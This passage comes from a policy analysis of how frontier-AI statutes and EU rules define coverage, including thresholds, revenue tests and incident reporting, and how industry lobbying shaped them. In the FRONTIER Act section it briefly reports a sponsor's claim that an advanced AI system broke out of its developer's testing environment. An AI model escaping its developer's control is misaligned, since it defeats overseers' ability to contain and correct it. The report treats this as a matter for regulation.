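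The duties were heavier than California's. A large developer could not release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It had to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of an increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In December 2025, days before Governor Kathy Hochul had to sign or veto the RAISE Act, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. Two people who had read her markup described it to Lapowsky. Legislators then negotiated some measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that they would amend it. In her approval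 message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, repeal the June text entirely and take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the two states' laws as identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

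The four developers from the California example show what the replacement did.

| Developer | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basalt ($20 billion revenue, $400 million training run) | full duties | full duties |
| Flint ($200 million revenue, $150 million run) | full duties | basic duties |
| Mica (almost no revenue, $300 million run) | full duties | basic duties |
| Quartz ($5 billion revenue, distilled model of 2×10^25 operations) | nothing yet | nothing |

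The change matters most to Mica. The likely real example in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* is Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue but probably carries out large training runs.

One of Lapowsky's sources said of the lost distillation clause, "They just let China off the hook," because the clause was supposed to cover companies like DeepSeek. Quartz's case suggests that it would have covered fewer of these companies than the source implied. At the price the other three paid for computing, Quartz's model cost about $25 million, so it would have been a frontier model in New York. But Quartz would not have been a large developer until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, which would take five models at that price. The clause would have covered a company that distils often or also trains very large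 models itself.

Copying California's text also changed New York's definition of harm, sometimes against the industry's interests. The June text set the threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and the new one lowers it to more than 50. The new text also uses California's longer version of the June phrase "no meaningful human intervention". But New York gave up early warning of stolen weights, because California's wording requires a report only after a death or injury.

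New York kept or added some terms that California lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and repeat violations cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and charge large developers for its running costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the terms New York dropped. Neither is in the June text, so if the bill ever contained them, legislators removed them before passing it.

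### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Industry groups spent months trying to stop the bill or weaken it. Transformer and Lapowsky found these activities and sums:

| Who | What they did in 2025 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs | hired lobbying firms in Albany and across the state | more than $250,000 |
| American Innovators Network | bought Google ads against the RAISE Act, shown over 6 million times | almost $60,000 |
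| American Innovators Network | bought Facebook ads, shown about 2 million times | $57,000 to almost $70,000 |
| NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | asked Hochul for a veto | not reported |
| Leading the Future, the super PAC of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | ran an attack ad against Bores, who was standing for Congress | not reported |
| Bores | held a fundraiser for Hochul | $250,000 raised |

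The American Innovators Network spent some of its money on other New York AI bills, so the total for the RAISE Act alone is lower than the sum of the rows.

This campaign may have frightened the governor into gutting the bill. Leading the Future launched its ad the same week Lapowsky reported Hochul's proposal, and one person who had seen the markup told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That person was guessing and was unhappy with the result, but the timing makes the guess reasonable.

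Other evidence does not fit this story well. Tech:NYC, which lobbies for New York's technology companies, had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources. The sources said that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences and went further than Tech:NYC had asked. The associations that wanted a veto did not get one, and the final law includes a regulator, which California's law does not. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had "no impact on government decisions". This is hard to check, but the largest single sum tied to Hochul in these reports came from the bill's own sponsor.

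Apart from any local lobbying, the governor had reasons to want California's text. President Trump had just said he would sign an order to create "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were proposing SB 53 as the national standard. A state that shared California's definitions was harder to accuse of adding to a patchwork of state laws. The text was also ready to copy, and the deadline was days away.

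The campaign as a whole reaches the first level on the scale of evidence, because its members asked for a weaker bill or none, and the bill became weaker. No group is on record as asking New York for the $500 million test or for the removal of distilled models. Those changes came from a text that other people had negotiated in Sacramento, where the associations had been lobbying all summer. If lobbying explains the changes, it was probably mostly the lobbying in Sacramento.

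Companies could also shape the original bill before there were versions of it to compare. Bores told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before and a second in December 2024. Some gave "very substantive engagement". Others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, declined to propose changes and later spent money trying to kill the bill.

### Illinois adds audits

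Illinois adopted California's definitions and added a new duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, its requirement that a large frontier developer have "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000", and its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Flint, Mica and Quartz therefore have the same status in Illinois as in New York.

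From January 1, 2028, Basalt, like any large frontier developer, would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it meets the law's requirements, including compliance with its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it will pass, a weakness that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that worked on the bill, described to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

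NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed Illinois SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Opponents mostly objected to the audits and did not contest the definitions. NetChoice's May 26 testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls the audit duty "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". TechNet's representative objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standard. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* warned against passing broad AI rules at the end of a session without enough deliberation.

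TechNet and NetChoice had a point about standards, since nobody had yet agreed how to audit a frontier developer. The American Innovators Network's objection to the Illinois bill was weaker. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few lawyers or none, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. But the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same test that New York's critics saw as a gift to start-ups, so his objection was largely irrelevant.

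The House passed the bill unanimously within days of NetChoice's testimony, and only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it. NetChoice then asked Governor JB Pritzker for a veto, again mainly because of the audits, but he signed the bill on July 6, 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill, although both belong to TechNet. The associations argued that audits were unworkable, while two of the companies that would have to undergo them disagreed. Andreessen Horowitz's groups were also divided. The American Innovators Network opposed the bill, but an arm of Leading the Future endorsed it after it passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

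Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could advance "aligned frameworks" and so create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI had asked California to accept federal rules in place of its own, but California did so only for incident reports. Illinois went further by treating a developer as compliant with its act to the extent that the developer meets a federal law the state has designated, provided that law requires equivalent audits. This clause matches OpenAI's request, but no published letter links the two.

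The Illinois law also uses preemption, reserving AI regulation to the state and barring cities from making their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written both main federal texts. They released the first, a 269-page discussion draft, in June 2026. Four colleagues from the two parties joined them, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call, and Trahan had already faced strong criticism over it.

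The second text, the FRONTIER Act, covers only frontier safety. The same six members introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both texts keep the 10^26 threshold but differ from the states, and from each other, on who has duties.

| | New York (2026) and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
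| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | the same | the same |
| Test for any duties | training such a model | training one, and revenue above $50 million | training such a model |
| Test for heavier duties | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years |
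| Test for the heaviest duties | none | none | revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years |
| Theft of weights is a critical safety incident | only if death or bodily injury results | always | always |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a company must have had "more than $50,000,000 in gross revenue" in the previous year to count as a frontier developer. Mica, which has almost no revenue, would have had no duties under the Act, even though its training run cost $300 million.

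The FRONTIER Act removed that minimum and added a spending test for the upper tiers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, praising the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) joins the spending and revenue tests with "and", so a developer must meet both. Suppose that over three years Basalt has spent $12 billion on AI, Mica $1.5 billion and Flint $400 million. Basalt lands in the top tier. Mica has spent enough for the middle tier but earned too little. Flint has earned enough but spent too little. Both therefore have only basic duties, whereas "or" would put them in the middle tier.

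The FRONTIER Act also closes a gap in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes the invented gang's attack on a hospital network if a gang member closely supervises the model. The federal bill adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the clause on weapons, which applies whether or not the model acts autonomously. If the model wrote malicious code that the gang could not have found publicly, the deaths would probably count even if a gang member approved each step. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a court would have to decide whether the code was one.

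A model's escape from its developer's control is reportable under the FRONTIER Act even if nobody is hurt. When the six introduced the bill, another sponsor, Erin Houchin, justified this by saying that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." These clauses undo much of the narrowing that California's lawmakers had done for opponents of SB 53, so a definition can lose an industry's amendments when another legislature adopts it.

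The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them, which favours developers. The Under Secretary would have to consider better training methods, which make a model of a given size more capable and so are a reason to lower the thresholds. Fir, the hypothetical newcomer that matches an older model with far fewer operations, would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

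Part of the bill's audit clause matches Illinois's almost word for word. Both require the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", followed by the same phrase about employing people with expertise in frontier model safety. The associations had failed to remove the audit requirement in Illinois and now faced it in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan may have copied the Illinois text, or advocates may have supplied the same draft to both legislatures.

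### Preemption and its definitions

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The restriction covers fewer subjects than the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, but it has no end date.

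The clause banning state rules defines "developer" differently from the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the ban protects any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. Quartz would therefore have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. Congress could let states cover the developers it left out by using the frontier definition in both places.

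Anthropic has written a rival bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are the same as California's, but the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If that list is complete, it leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons and the other crimes in California's definition.

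The definition also determines what a developer must assess and report in California, whereas in Anthropic's draft it would determine when the government may stop a model. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a temporary order without going to court. A narrow definition deprives the public of a report in California, but under Anthropic's draft it could deprive the government of the power to prevent a disaster.

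Safety advocates objected strongly. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer criticised the draft for setting no standards for the evaluators who would check models and for making it harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on preemption of state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

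### Why companies want one rule

A company can benefit when another state copies a definition, even one the company dislikes. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, Basalt would have had to price its training runs at cloud rates for New York and add up its affiliates' revenue for California. If a thief had copied its weights without hurting anyone, Basalt might have owed New York a report within 72 hours and California nothing. The March version leaves Basalt with one coverage test and one list of incidents, and it can satisfy both states by meeting the shorter deadline. Since Basalt already complies in California, the main new risk is that a second attorney general can punish it.

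Copying also spreads any concession companies won in the first state. Nobody had to persuade Illinois to exempt developers from reporting thefts of weights that injure no one, because that exception came with California's text. Trade associations therefore have good reason to concentrate on whichever legislature writes a definition first. The copied text also includes wording they failed to keep out, such as "materially contribute," which BSA had opposed.

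OpenAI's Chris Lehane told The New York Times that the combination of New York and California was "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred one federal standard, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Leading the Future argues more aggressively that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China win the race for AI leadership. CCIA and other associations also argue for a national framework, so that companies don't have to follow bills in fifty capitals.

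The argument has force where state laws conflict, as the original New York and California texts did, but it weakens each time a state adopts California's definitions, because companies then face less variation. The remaining differences are mostly in the duties the laws impose. Illinois requires audits, which California does not, and a Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic has taken a different position on that proposal from other large technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

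Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and the federal rules proposed in exchange for preemption have become stricter. In May 2026 Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer argued that week that the Illinois vote had made this offer untenable and that any federal deal would now need outside audits. Two months later, the FRONTIER Act included them. The groups that wanted a single national standard had opposed earlier, weaker federal rules, and may have been offered a stricter standard as a result. But Obernolte and Trahan might have included audits anyway, since their June draft already provided for them.

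### A prediction for "frontier model"

Any frontier safety law that Congress or a state enacts before the end of 2028, including any amendment to SB 53, will probably define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations or higher. That threshold has stayed the same through a change of president, a veto in California, the rewrite in New York and two rounds of drafting in Congress. Legislators of both parties use it, and the associations now focus on audits. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator move the threshold in only one direction.

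As more models pass the compute threshold, lawmakers are more likely to raise it than lower it, because newly covered companies will have a reason to ask for 10^27 operations. The revenue and spending tests are much less settled, and the next round of joint lobbying over coverage will probably concentrate on them.

This prediction will be wrong if any enacted statute puts catastrophic-risk duties on the developer of a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whether through a lower threshold, a distillation clause like New York's or a test of what the model can do. A serious accident with a distilled or unusually efficient model could lead to such a statute, and so could the recommendations that California's Department of Technology must deliver by January 1, 2027.

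## "General-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. Officials can change that threshold without a new statute, whereas in California only the legislature can. Companies fought over the Act's definitions while it was a draft, and since its adoption much of the lobbying has concerned the guidance on how to apply them.

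### What the Act defines

The Act treats systems and models separately. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The inference requirement excludes programs that only follow rules a person wrote. A general-purpose AI model is the trained component inside many such systems. It must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. For example, GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Neither definition mentions AI agents, so whether the Act covers an agent depends on these general terms.

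Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to such capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 51 adds a numerical threshold to this changing standard by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It makes these adjustments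 through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

*Legal Considerations* points out that passing the compute threshold is enough to classify a model in Europe, but that models can also be classified in other ways. Under SB 53, a model must pass the threshold. The four invented developers from the California example show the difference, assuming they all offer their models in Europe.

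| Developer | Training operations | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basalt ($20 billion revenue) | 3.2×10^26 | full duties | presumed systemic risk |
| Flint ($200 million revenue) | 1.2×10^26 | basic duties | presumed systemic risk |
| Mica (almost no revenue) | 2.4×10^26 | basic duties | presumed systemic risk |
| Quartz ($5 billion revenue, distilled model) | 2×10^25 | nothing | presumed systemic risk |

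The Act has no revenue test for systemic risk, so Flint and Mica get no relief for being small. Quartz could argue in its notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3 is below both, but the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

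The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most alone. A model that can write poems, sort job applications and answer medical questions has no single use, so it did not clearly fit any of these categories.

In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the difficult details to the Commission. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that month, the busiest of the year. The American Chamber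 of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a different approach. General-purpose systems would not be high-risk by default, but developers of "foundation models", a term from a Stanford paper, would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks. If their models generated content, they would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

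OpenAI had argued for part of this result. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to officials in September 2022. The paper acknowledged that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways but said, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on the company that applies a model to a risky task. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the separate category for foundation models.

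### Ten requests and the final Act

After the Parliament's vote, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in private talks known as trilogues. Companies sent papers to the member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained some of them from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. In its 134-page paper, Meta copied the negotiators' working table, which showed the three institutions' texts side by side, and put "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the final compromise.

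| Request | Who made it | Result in the 2024 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | OpenAI, 2022; Microsoft and Google | granted |
| Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its output could pass for a person's | OpenAI, 2022 | granted |
| Leave drafting job descriptions and exam questions out of "high-risk" | OpenAI, 2022 | granted |
| Cover only the most capable foundation models | Microsoft, October 2023 | partly granted; other models have lighter duties |
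| Have no special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | refused |
| Do not require independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | granted |
| Leave out models that are not on the market | Microsoft, 2023 | mostly granted |
| Replace "environmental impact" with energy efficiency | Microsoft, 2023 | mostly granted; developers record energy consumption |
| Do not require disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | refused |
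| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video | Microsoft, 2023; Google wanted only deepfakes | refused |

Companies got all or most of what they asked for in six of these ten requests, and part of it in one. That rate may or may not overstate their success, because a campaign group and a journalist chose which requests to publicise. The companies also disagreed with each other. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that it would be enough to label AI content and tell users they were talking to a machine, while Microsoft and Google later tried to exempt text from such duties.

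The evidence that lobbying caused these changes varies from row to row. OpenAI asked officials to remove one particular amendment, which the Parliament then left out, so coincidence is less likely there than with a general plea for lighter rules. Microsoft wasn't alone in its request about independent experts, as the US government had suggested edits in August 2023 recommending that these experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

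Microsoft's October paper is weaker evidence of influence than its date suggests. In the paper, dated October 13, Microsoft asked the EU to focus on the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. If so, the company may have adjusted its request to a compromise that was already taking shape, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit it with the negotiators' idea.

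Each of these papers came from a single company, so they do not show what DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA Europe or BSA obtained. The clearest joint request of 2023 was an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for businesses that develop or use foundation models.

### Who decides what is high-risk

The Commission's original proposal automatically classified a system as high-risk if its purpose was on a list covering areas such as employment, education and policing. Many companies objected. Uber complained that the list covered all AI used in employment "instead of a case-by-case assessment". The Parliament let developers opt out if they notified the authorities that their system posed no significant risk, and during the trilogues the Commission proposed a filter with three conditions.

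The final Act has four. A system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgment;
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

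A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. If an employer buys one tool that puts CVs into a standard format and another that scores candidates on their work history, the formatting tool passes the filter, but the scoring tool does not because it profiles applicants.

The developer applies the filter to its own product. The Parliament's legal service warned that an early version left "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether a system was high-risk, and more than a hundred civil society organisations called it a loophole. Negotiators kept the filter anyway. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He was comparing the text with OpenAI's request, and many other companies had wanted the same thing.

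Microsoft also wanted developers to show their assessment only if an authority asked for it, without having to notify anyone. The Act requires them to record the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The large American developers wanted lighter duties, but two European start-ups had better access to governments. Mistral, a French developer that launched in spring 2023, raised €105 million within weeks. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had called for more regulation while in office. After a dinner with President Macron, Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the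 next week. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The company argued in its lobbying papers that the EU should regulate applications of AI, not models.

In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The compromise reached in December imposed documentation and copyright duties on all general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system over that threshold.

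Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us". Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". The threshold spared both companies while raising costs for OpenAI, their much larger competitor. But neither had asked for it. Both had wanted no rules on models at all, and the threshold was a compromise with Parliament, which refused to go that far. The episode still fits Stigler's observation that small companies can have more influence in politics than in the market.

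The companies did not split cleanly between Europe and America. Google's objection to a special tier for advanced models put it closer to Mistral than to Microsoft. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, counted Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the companies determined to weaken the rules on foundation models.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end. This hints at coordination, but Mistral had its own reasons to fight the rules, and the American companies could have lobbied less without any agreement because a competitor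 was already doing the work.

France also wanted relief for developers that release open-source models, as Mistral did. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as openly lobbying for such exemptions. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork but not from the copyright rules, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The guidelines of July 2025

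The Act does not quantify "significant generality", so a company with a modest language model could not be sure whether the law covered it. The Commission consulted the public from April 22 to May 22, 2025 and published guidelines in July. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation paper had suggested 10^22, so the final threshold excludes more small models. A weather model trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify because it produces none of these outputs.

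Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the operations that went into the original. Those duties cover only its own changes. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company can't know or estimate the original figure, a fixed number replaces it, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk.

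Suppose a software company fine-tunes Basalt's model with 10^25 operations. This is below the threshold of about 1.1×10^26, a third of the 3.2×10^26 operations Basalt used to train the model, so the company has no duties as a developer. If Basalt keeps its figure secret and outsiders cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3×10^24, and its customer has those duties for the same modification.

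Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft guidelines with the final ones. Both use the one-third figure, but the final version states that the figure applies only to outside companies, and that anything the original developer does to its own model, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model. A large developer can therefore update a model many times without creating a new one. The change is not clear evidence of influence by the large developers, because downstream companies, researchers and civil society groups also commented, and any of them might have wanted this point clarified.

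The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### Systemic risk in the code of practice

The Act also provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen experts led the drafting, with over 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objects that the large American developers also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many groups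 to follow.

The companies lobbied hard. Meta called the second draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The code's most important definitional change was to the list of risks that developers must always assess. Early drafts included violations of fundamental rights. The third draft moved these to a secondary category that applies only if the developer identifies such a risk, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*. The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions.

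The drafters reasoned that a developer can't foresee every use of its model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for the harms those products cause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made much the same argument about high-risk uses since 2022. The argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, because the model's developer may never learn that the tool exists. It is weaker for bias the model acquired in training, because only the developer can fully examine the model.

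The AI Act's definition of systemic risk still mentions fundamental rights, so the code changed the term's practical effect without amending the Act. Three of the code's four core risks resemble parts of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta is still subject to the Act and has to show compliance in some other way. The large developers had lobbied against many of the same provisions, but they disagreed over whether to accept the final code.

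### The 2026 amendments

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a wider package on digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI part and passed it quickly so that the high-risk rules would not take effect on August 2, 2026. The amendments entered into force six days before that date.

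The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves most duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", a category that can make AI in a product such as a lift high-risk. Under the amended text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would therefore normally be excluded, while software that detects a hand in the door would still count as a safety component. The regulation also moves machinery to a separate set of rules.

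| Definition | What happened after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| AI system | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI model | unchanged in the Act; the guidelines added the 10^23 test |
| High-impact capabilities, and the presumption at 10^25 | unchanged by the 2026 amendments |
| Systemic risk | unchanged in the Act; the code put four risks first |
| Safety component | narrowed in 2026 |
| Banned uses of AI | widened in 2026 |

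The last change went against developers. The amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

Campaigners argue that the Commission's wider package adopted key messages from large technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The Centre invited CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and others to respond. The Commission said the reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which was a real obstacle regardless of lobbying. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed.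 The largest developers would most likely have tried to delay those duties if they had controlled the amendments.

### Later lobbying, not less

Companies lobbied early on the Act even though the EU could update its threshold later. By autumn 2023, 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had reported for that year were with industry and trade associations. Because later changes were possible, companies could keep lobbying, and they did so on the guidelines and the code.

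Since adoption, the 10^25 threshold has attracted less visible pressure than the wording around it. One likely reason is that developers can rebut the presumption it creates. A developer just above the threshold can argue privately that its own model poses no systemic risk, which is easier than persuading the Commission to raise the number for everyone. Trade associations can offer little help because the argument depends on one company's confidential test results.

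In California, CalChamber's coalition presumably fought the Attorney General's power over the definition because it expected an official to widen the law. Lawmakers removed that power, yet OpenAI returned within a year to ask for changes to SB 53. A definition fixed in statute doesn't end the lobbying, but it forces companies to go back to the legislature, where bills, amendments and votes are public. In the EU, a developer that wants the 10^25 threshold raised would have to convince the Commission, and the change would take effect unless the Parliament or the member states objected.

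## "Consequential decision" and "controlling factor" in laws on automated decisions

Laws on frontier models apply according to the size of the model, while laws on automated decisions apply according to what people use software to decide. A consequential decision is one that affects somebody's access to a job, a loan, a home, medical care or something similarly important. States largely agree on which decisions count. California and Colorado both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado adds insurance and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

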